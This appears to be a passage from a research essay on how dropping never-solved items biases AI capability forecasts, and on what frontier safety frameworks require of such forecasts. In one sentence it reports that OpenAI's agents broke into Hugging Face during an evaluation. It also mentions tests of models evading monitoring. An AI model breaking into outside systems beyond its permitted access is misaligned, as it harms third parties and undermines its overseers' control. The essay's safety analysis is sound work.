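Bounds treat every possible value as equally worth considering. Sensitivity analysis instead starts from the forecaster's best guess and asks how wrong it would have to be to change a decision. The usual tool is a pattern-mixture model, which treats the full score as a mixture of two groups with separate averages. If D* is the guess for the dropped items and δ is the error in that guess, then

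F = f × K + (1 − f) × (D* + δ)

The data contain no information about δ, so the forecaster tries different values. The value at which the conclusion changes is the tipping point.

In the example, guessing that the target solves 10% of the dropped items gives a forecast of 0.45 for the full score. Suppose a developer would take extra precautions if the score reached 0.50. The kept items contribute 0.42, so the dropped ones would have to contribute 0.08. The target would therefore have to solve eight of the 30 dropped items (27%) instead of three. If it still solved only one of the ten erratic items, it would need to solve seven of the 20 never-solved ones.

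The calculation requires no assumption about the dropped items, but judging whether 27% is plausible does. For 27% to be correct, the guess would have to be about 17 points too low. Xu and colleagues' map-back seems to have missed the dropped MATH items by about that much without an anchor, so a developer shouldn't treat this margin as safe.

The tipping point also depends heavily on the forecast for the kept items:

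| Target's accuracy on the kept items | Accuracy on the dropped items that brings the total to 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 38% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 65% | 15% |
| 70% | 3% |

Because the rule keeps 70 items and drops 30, a 5-point error on the kept items moves the tipping point by about 12 points. Reporting only the 27% therefore makes the conclusion look more secure than it is.

A tipping point for the full score is a poor safety test, because a target that solved all five hazardous items and none of the other 25 dropped ones would score 0.47, below the level at which the developer planned to act. The safety team should set a separate threshold for the hazardous items, such as solving any one of them half the time. The tipping point is then the same as that threshold, so calculating it adds nothing, and the team needs other evidence about whether the target will reach it.

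### Modelling why items are missing

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate the missing part instead of guessing it. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman 1977, published in *Econometrica* in 1979) discusses the wages of married women. Economists could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and those women might have earned more than the others would have. Heckman notes that the same bias arises when analysts themselves discard incomplete records, which is closer to what forecasters do.

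The model has two equations. Applied to test items, the first describes selection and the second describes the target's score:

R = 1 if γ′W + u > 0, and otherwise R = 0

Y = β′X + ε, observed only if R = 1

W and X are lists of item characteristics, such as subject and length, and γ and β are their weights. The terms u and ε stand for everything the characteristics leave out. If they are correlated, the kept items are unusual in ways that also affect the score. Heckman assumes that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average score on kept items is then

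E(Y | R = 1) = β′X + ρ × σ × λ(γ′W), where λ(v) = φ(v) / Φ(v)

Here ρ is the correlation between u and ε, σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The ratio λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is about 0.2 for an item that had a 90% chance of being kept and about 1.8 for an item that had a 10% chance. An item that was kept despite a low chance usually had a large u and so, if ρ is positive, probably a large ε as well.

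To apply the correction, an analyst estimates each item's chance of being kept, computes λ from it, and includes λ as an extra variable when fitting the scores of the kept items. The coefficient on λ estimates ρ × σ, and subtracting the λ term leaves an estimate of β that applies to all items.

The method works much better if W includes a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) shows this with simulated data in which the true correlation was −0.7. With 500 observations, the estimate was −0.54 (standard error 0.15) when such a variable was included and −0.13 (standard error 0.73) when it was not. The second estimate is nearly useless because it relies only on the curvature of λ, which comes from the assumption of normal errors.

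A wrong assumption about the errors can do more damage than a missing variable. When Toomet and Henningsen generated skewed errors in a closely related model, the fit often failed to converge. In one case where it did converge, it gave an estimate of −0.55 for a parameter whose true value was zero, with a standard error small enough (0.06) to make the estimate look precise.

Item forecasts don't fit the model well. The model assumes normal errors, which poorly describe pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, although a version exists for yes-or-no outcomes. A more basic problem arises if the forecaster includes the small models' scores in W. Those scores determine exactly which items the rule keeps, so every kept item has an estimated selection probability of 1, λ is zero, and the model makes no correction. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to describe the items by subject, length and similar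 features instead, and treat the small models' results as partly random.

It is also hard to find a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, because almost anything that makes an item easier for small models also makes it easier for the target model.

### Attempts per item as the missing variable

One candidate is the number of attempts the small models make at each item. Under a rule that keeps any item solved at least once, an item with pass rate p has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of being kept after n attempts. More attempts raise the chance of selection but can't change what the target model can later do. If a developer assigned the number of attempts at random, say 10 for some items and 1,000 for others, that number would also be unrelated to difficulty. This is only a proposal, as no published study seems to have tried it on benchmark items.

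*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of researchers, did something similar by randomly varying payment offers and reminders to obtain the variable that Heckman's method needs. Of the people who got neither, 1.9% responded, compared with about 4.5% of those who got a payment offer and two reminders.

The closest precedent is *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024), which uses the number of requests sent to each person. It shows that if people's answers stay the same over time, researchers don't need to randomise this number and can instead just record which request each person answered.

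This should carry over to test items, because a fixed small model has the same chance of success on every attempt at a given item, and the target's ability doesn't depend on when the small model first succeeded. A developer could give every item the same large number of attempts and record which attempt succeeded first. Randomising the number of attempts would only lose information, because some items would get fewer.

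The record allows a comparison between items that were easy to keep and items that the rule barely kept. If r′ is a smaller number of attempts and r a larger one, the target's average on items first solved between the two is

[E(Y × R_r) − E(Y × R_r′)] / [P(R_r = 1) − P(R_r′ = 1)]

Suppose small models solved 60 of the 70 kept items within 10 attempts and the other ten only within 100. Suppose also that the target model solves 39 of the 60 early items (65%) but only three of the ten late ones (30%). The dropped items are probably harder still, so the target's average on them seems more likely to be below 30% than above it. A forecaster could use an older large model and its own small models to estimate how the large model's success rate falls as the small models need more attempts, then assume that the same pattern holds for the new target.

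Harris and colleagues applied their method to a survey that asked students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whether they planned a career in entrepreneurship. Only about 15% responded. Among men, 37.8% of early respondents and 36.6% of late respondents said yes. Among women, the share rose from 16.9% to 18.0%. The correction reduced the gap between men and women from 20 percentage points to 18 in the main estimate, and to 12 in a simpler version. In another test, they reconstructed a Norwegian survey whose true answers were available from official records. Their 95% intervals contained the true answer for five of six questions, whereas the respondents' uncorrected averages differed significantly from it on all six.

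That is encouraging, but most of the students never answered, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for this group depend heavily on the shape of the curve they assume. Estimates for items that small models never solved have the same problem. When a small model's pass rate on an item is extremely low, the number of attempts has practically no effect on selection, and the items that small models solved late may be a poor guide to the ones they never solved.

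The method also requires that extra attempts never cause an item to be dropped. A rule based on a single success meets this condition. Xu and colleagues' filter does not, because more attempts could show that a cluster improves too slowly to stay in the predictable subset.

### Weighting the kept items

Inverse-probability weighting is simpler. Each kept item counts for more if it had a smaller chance of being kept:

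F = (1/N) × Σ (R × Y / π)

Weighting counts each kept item 1/π times, where π is the item's chance of being kept, given the small models' scores. A kept item with a 50% chance counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar item that the rule dropped. Weighting requires the scores to be missing at random and π to be above zero for every item. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) lists weighting and bounds among the most widely used corrections in field experiments.

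A fixed selection rule meets the first requirement but not the second. Every kept item has a π of 1 and every never-solved item a π of 0, so nothing in the formula represents the dropped items. In the example, the formula gives 42/100, or 0.42, which treats the dropped items as failures. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of N and gives 42/70, or 0.60, which treats the dropped items as no harder than the kept ones. These results are the two ends of the narrower range from the section on bounds. An analyst running the software could easily miss that either result depends on an assumption about the dropped items.

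Developers can make weighting work by keeping a random sample of never-solved items. This is mainly worthwhile for long agent tasks that are too expensive to run in full. Suppose a test suite has 500 never-solved tasks, and the developer runs a random 50 on the finished target and gives each a weight of 10. If the target can solve 30% of the 500, the estimate of that share will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. The developer should still run every hazardous task and give each a weight of 1.

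### Models that keep every item

Another approach is to avoid dropping items. Item response theory, which assigns each model an ability and each item a difficulty, can combine results even when models were tested on different items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated this for products such as security software. In one case, a weak product was tested only on easy attacks and a strong one mostly on hard ones. Ranking products by average score produced a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while an item response model recovered the ranking perfectly. Kang generated the data from the same kind of model, which favours the method. Kang also warns that the method still needs enough overlap between products and tests.

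*Item Response Scaling Laws* turns this into a forecasting method. Truong and colleagues found that ability θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C, so they forecast a benchmark score in two steps:

θ = m × log C + c

score = (1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Each series of models has constants m and c. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The method forecasts ability once, then converts it into an expected result on every question, including the hard ones.

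The models came from DataDecide, ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and were trained on 25 datasets. Truong and colleagues used the models from five datasets to estimate the traits of the questions and tested the method on models from the other 20. They used the probability of the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. In simulations, they could then estimate question difficulty from as few as two models, compared with at least 64 when using right-or-wrong marks.

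One of their experiments resembles the problem of dropped items. They split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated each model's ability from the easy half alone, and used that estimate to predict the scaling curve for the hard half. They also used ARC Easy to predict ARC Challenge, and ability estimates from the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.99. They conclude that ability transfers reliably from easy to hard questions, although they plot the errors without stating an average.

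However, Truong and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the hard questions from the results of other models with up to a billion parameters, the same size as the target. A developer training the strongest model yet has no such models, and the researchers acknowledge that the method needs difficulties estimated from earlier results. The method also produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions were too similar in difficulty to separate the models. In a second study, of repeated attempts at 120 questions, the researchers themselves removed questions with extremely low pass rates because these did not help to tell models apart.

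### Why failures give only a lower limit on difficulty

An item response model can include an item that no small model has solved, but it can't determine how hard the item is. As the assumed difficulty increases, the probability that every small model fails every attempt rises toward 1, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Software usually returns a finite number because analysts include a prior assumption about typical difficulties, but for an unsolved item that number mostly reflects the prior.

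Repeated failures rule out low difficulties. After 100 straight failures, the best small model's pass rate is unlikely to be above 3%, so with a discrimination of 1, the item's difficulty is probably at least about 3.5 units above that model's ability. After 10,000, it is probably at least about 8.1 units above. There is no upper limit on the difficulty until a stronger model solves the item. If a model solves it half the time, the item's difficulty equals that model's ability.

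A lower limit on difficulty implies an upper limit on the target's pass rate if the forecaster can predict how much more able the target will be. The table assumes a discrimination of 1.

| Failed attempts by the best small model | Highest plausible pass rate if the target is 4 units more able | If it is 8 units more able |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 47% |

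For a hazardous item, this is more informative than bounds of 0 and 1. It also gives a reason to make more attempts at hazardous items, even if every attempt fails.

But the limit assumes a discrimination of 1, and nobody can estimate the discrimination of an item that no model has solved. If the true value is 2, each unit of ability counts double, and the results in the second column apply instead of those in the first. After 10,000 failures, the highest plausible pass rate would then be 47% instead of 1.6%. High discrimination means that an item's pass rate rises sharply with ability, so the calculation is least reliable for the items most likely to jump. It also assumes that one general ability determines success. A target model that had improved unusually fast at a particular skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could exceed the limit.

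### Learning the shape of the curve from other models

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to forecast a model's task scores without assuming they follow a particular curve. The training data covers 66 tasks in each of 144 training runs, for models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new model, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 pieces of text, then forecasts the scores for the rest of the run.

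The network forecasts every task, so no selection rule can bias it, and it also works on tasks it has never seen. When the developers held back 13 of the 66 tasks, its error on them was lower than that of logistic curves fitted to those same tasks, even though the curves were given the new model's true future loss. Roughly 90% of the network's advantage came from learning how scores develop during training, and the rest came from the text probabilities.

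The network also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they are close to accurate on average. They could still fail on the rare tasks that jump, because a few misses among thousands of ordinary forecasts would hardly change that percentage. For a task that starts flat, the forecast can be based only on how often similar flat tasks later rose in the training data. That data comes from models of up to a billion parameters, so it contains few examples of abilities that appear at much larger sizes.

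The forecasts are for whole tasks, not single items, and all 66 tasks are classification tasks, where a model picks from a list of answers. A developer could train a similar network on item-level records from many models, including large ones, but this would require far more data about hard items than is public.

### What a forecast should report

None of these methods can recover the target's score on never-solved items from the kept items alone. Forecasters can still show this gap by listing the dropped items, giving bounds, backtesting the dropped items separately, and making a separate forecast for the hazardous ones.

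Outsiders need the list of dropped items to calculate bounds or a tipping point. Heckman distinguishes censored samples from truncated ones. Analysts can estimate each case's chance of being included only if the sample is censored, because then they know about the excluded cases too. A developer who publishes only the kept items gives outsiders a truncated sample. A useful list would include each dropped item's small-model scores, the number of attempts and the reason for dropping it. For hazardous items, anonymous labels would be enough.

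Forecasters should label the hazardous items before applying the selection rule. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) proposes something similar for tests that stop before an AI agent has attempted every task. Before anyone publishes a comparison, its rule uses existing labels, such as subject area and difficulty, to report whether the test skipped an important group. It also requires evaluators to define any finer groups in advance. Otherwise a developer could decide after the fact that the missing items were unimportant.

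In the 100-item example, forecasters would then report a forecast of 0.45, with worst-case bounds of 0.42 and 0.72 and a warning that the total reaches 0.50 if the dropped items average 27%. They would also disclose that the rule had dropped all five hazardous items. They should add a second, wider pair of bounds that allows for errors on the kept items.

When the target model is ready, the developer should compare the forecast with the result separately for the kept and the dropped items. In result B of the example, the full score matched the forecast exactly, but this comparison would show an error of eight items in each group. Repeating it over several models would show whether the dropped items usually score above the forecast, and by how much, so the next forecaster could choose a better value for δ than a guess.

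Hazardous items also need their own forecast. The forecaster can run many more attempts at each one, score its steps separately, or finetune small models on a safer related task. The forecaster can then state the highest pass rate consistent with the observed failures, assuming a given gain in ability. If none of this gives a usable signal, the forecast should be that the target model will solve anywhere from zero to all five hazardous items.

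## What safety rules ask of capability forecasts

A forecast that the target model will solve anywhere from none to all five hazardous items may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it gives a safety team little to plan with. How much this matters depends on when the developer makes its safety decisions. A developer that tests the finished model before release can still notice capabilities the forecast missed, but one that used the forecast to choose its security measures or test dates may discover them too late.

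### What the published rules cover

Leading developers publish plans for managing severe risks, called frontier safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to describe how and when they will test for dangerous capabilities, and how the results will affect decisions about developing or deploying a model. Developers also name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

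A threshold like this describes an ability, but evaluators still have to choose the test items that measure it. A developer could commit to watching for weapons-related abilities and still rely on a forecast that leaves out every hard biology item.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that frameworks also have some legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

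Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which let a developer justify almost any response to an uncertain forecast.

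These scores cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Companies have also changed their rules since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. So the 2025 scores can't show whether the current frameworks require a forecast before training. Recent safety reports give better evidence of when developers assess their models.

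### When developers decide

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses one model against capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers independent external testing. A biased forecast could not change those results, though it could affect how well Google had prepared for them.

Anthropic's report covers unreleased models as well, and describes a review before a model's internal deployment. Among its limitations, the report lists that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". This limitation appears in a chapter on misaligned models. The chapter's first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and evidence from earlier models would support that claim less well if abilities changed suddenly.

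However, Anthropic doesn't always wait for a finished model. As Zinner reported, it judged that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research partly because of models it expected to build. There is no sign that it based those expectations on a benchmark with items removed.

Under Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI and its competitors would make the decision partway through training. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki chose loss partly because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Another reason, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, is that loss might give early warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed.

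No company seems to have announced a safety decision based on a benchmark forecast that left out unpredictable items, so the danger that such a forecast would directly mislead a decision is still hypothetical. The harm from being unprepared is easier to estimate.

### What a missed jump costs

When tests of the finished model decide which safeguards it needs, failing to forecast a jump mainly leaves less time to prepare them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an idea of how long that preparation can take. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic finished in October 2026, after about seven and a half months.

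This was a research project to improve existing safeguards, so other preparations may be quicker. But a developer that began similar work only after testing a finished model would have to hold the model back for months or release it with weaker protection. AISI's trend for long cyberattacks was more than a year too slow, so it would have been a poor basis for scheduling that work.

Internal use adds a second problem, because a company's staff may use a model long before the public can. 机器之心 reports scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scores 179.4, while an unreleased model from November 2026 that Anthropic already uses internally scores 186.3. The internal model's 6.9-point lead is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. If a company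 runs its tests only before public release, a model with an unexpected ability could already be writing code or doing research inside the company.

A waiting period reduces this exposure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also suggested legislation under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two weeks may be long enough to run many of the tests, but not to build a safeguard that takes seven months. Testing also carries risks. During one evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

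A missed jump does more harm if a developer uses the forecast to decide how well to protect a model during training. If the developer expects the model to be harmless and trains it on poorly secured computers, someone could steal a copy. Testing the original afterwards might reveal the danger, but the thief would still have the copy. Using a forecast to schedule tests can cause a similar problem, because the model may acquire the dangerous ability well before the first test.

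Stelling and colleagues recommend adding safety margins to thresholds because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. A developer worried about a 50% pass rate might therefore act at 20%. This works if the pass rate rises slowly enough for the developer to test a model while the rate is between 20% and 50%. If small models score zero and the target model scores 90%, the lower threshold gives no earlier warning than the higher one. For items like these, testing more often during training would help more than a wider margin.

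### Why misses and false alarms deserve different weights

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. One forecast can therefore be worse than another even if both are equally inaccurate.

A simple calculation makes the difference explicit. Suppose a precaution costs c whether or not it turns out to be necessary, and prevents harm worth h if the model is dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the precaution is worthwhile when

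p × h > c, or p > c/h

If the harm would cost 50 times as much as the precaution, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 2%. If later tests would prevent most of the harm anyway, acting early might save only four times the cost of the precaution, and the developer could wait until the probability exceeded 25%. The same forecast can therefore justify stronger security during training but not a delay in release.

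Backtests usually don't distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. In Xu and colleagues' mean error of 1.55 points, for example, errors of the same size count equally in either direction. Never-solved items tend to push the result above the forecast, which is the more dangerous direction when those items are hazardous. A backtest for safety should count misses in each direction separately and give more weight to missed hazards.

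False alarms still matter. A developer who assumed that the next model would solve every hazardous item would never miss one, but would get the same warning before every training run. Staff would soon ignore it, and safeguards against an unlikely danger might take money and people from a more pressing one.

Choosing values for p and h is also hard. Few developers have said clearly how much risk they would accept, so outsiders can rarely tell which probability would make a company act. A forecaster can still report the chance that the target passes each hazard threshold and leave the trade-offs to whoever makes the decision.

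### Compute is an incomplete guide

A legal threshold for training compute is a very crude capability forecast, because lawmakers use one number to predict which models will need oversight. It isn't based on test items, so it doesn't leave any out. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心.

Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so a model's loss is now a better guide to its abilities than its total training compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, though, because developers also need it for experiments,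 synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said relying on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. The lower threshold would cover more models, but further improvements in algorithms would eventually weaken it too.

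The same improvements can make forecasts from a scaling curve inaccurate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but become more valuable as compute grows. In an example with made-up numbers, a new design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who applied the factor of 1.1 to the larger run would underestimate its effective compute by a factor of about 3.6. If all the small models used the new design, their scaling curve might capture some of the growth in its benefit, but only if that growth was already visible at their sizes.

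Using loss instead of compute accounts for better pretraining algorithms, but it still leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
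| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper bound. A safety team needs the upper bound because it wants to know the most a model might be able to do.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would be easy to game. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could make the loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. A developer could just as easily make a forecast look safer, without changing the model, by choosing which test items to drop.

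### One index can hide several trends

An index of finished models' scores does capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind keeps such an index internally. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed the higher score to more compute and organisational investment, and in its safety report it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

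So even a steady trend can be a poor forecast for the next model. An index built from many benchmarks can hide a jump on hazardous items even more easily than the full score in the 100-item example.

The choice of index also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past results on four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, and the fourth did not. 机器之心 notes that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 without a comparable acceleration in its index scores.

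Combining developers can also obscure when each one's progress sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best score on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. The change came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Someone forecasting Anthropic's next model from the industry-wide trend would have expected the acceleration about a year too early.

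Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index for trained models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would catch more kinds of change than any single number, but it could still miss a jump on a few biology or cyberattack items.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's forecast because they don't know how much compute it used to train its models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public records up to August 12, 2026 on a selected sample of 62 AI systems. Only seven had both a training compute figure and a time horizon from METR. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. It was available for all 35 systems with openly available weights, but none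 of those had a METR time horizon.

Costa argues that an analyst can't treat the missing compute figures as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. The gap resembles the one left by never-solved items. No closed system from 2026 in the sample has a compute figure, so the analyst has no comparable case from which to estimate the missing ones. McCandlish's disclosure narrows the gap only slightly, because an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of one company's models doesn't give a compute figure for any of them.

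Some forecasts would still be hard to check even with complete compute figures, because the tests change too. Costa compared seven systems' results on two versions of METR's time-horizon test. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If a developer made a forecast on the old version and checked it on the new one, the result could look like a small jump even though only the test had changed.

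Outside evaluators with inside access can see more, but they can't always publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies to test unreleased models. These evaluators could also compare the forecast for each dropped item with the finished model's result, then publish how many hazardous items had forecasts that were too low, without revealing the items or the training compute.
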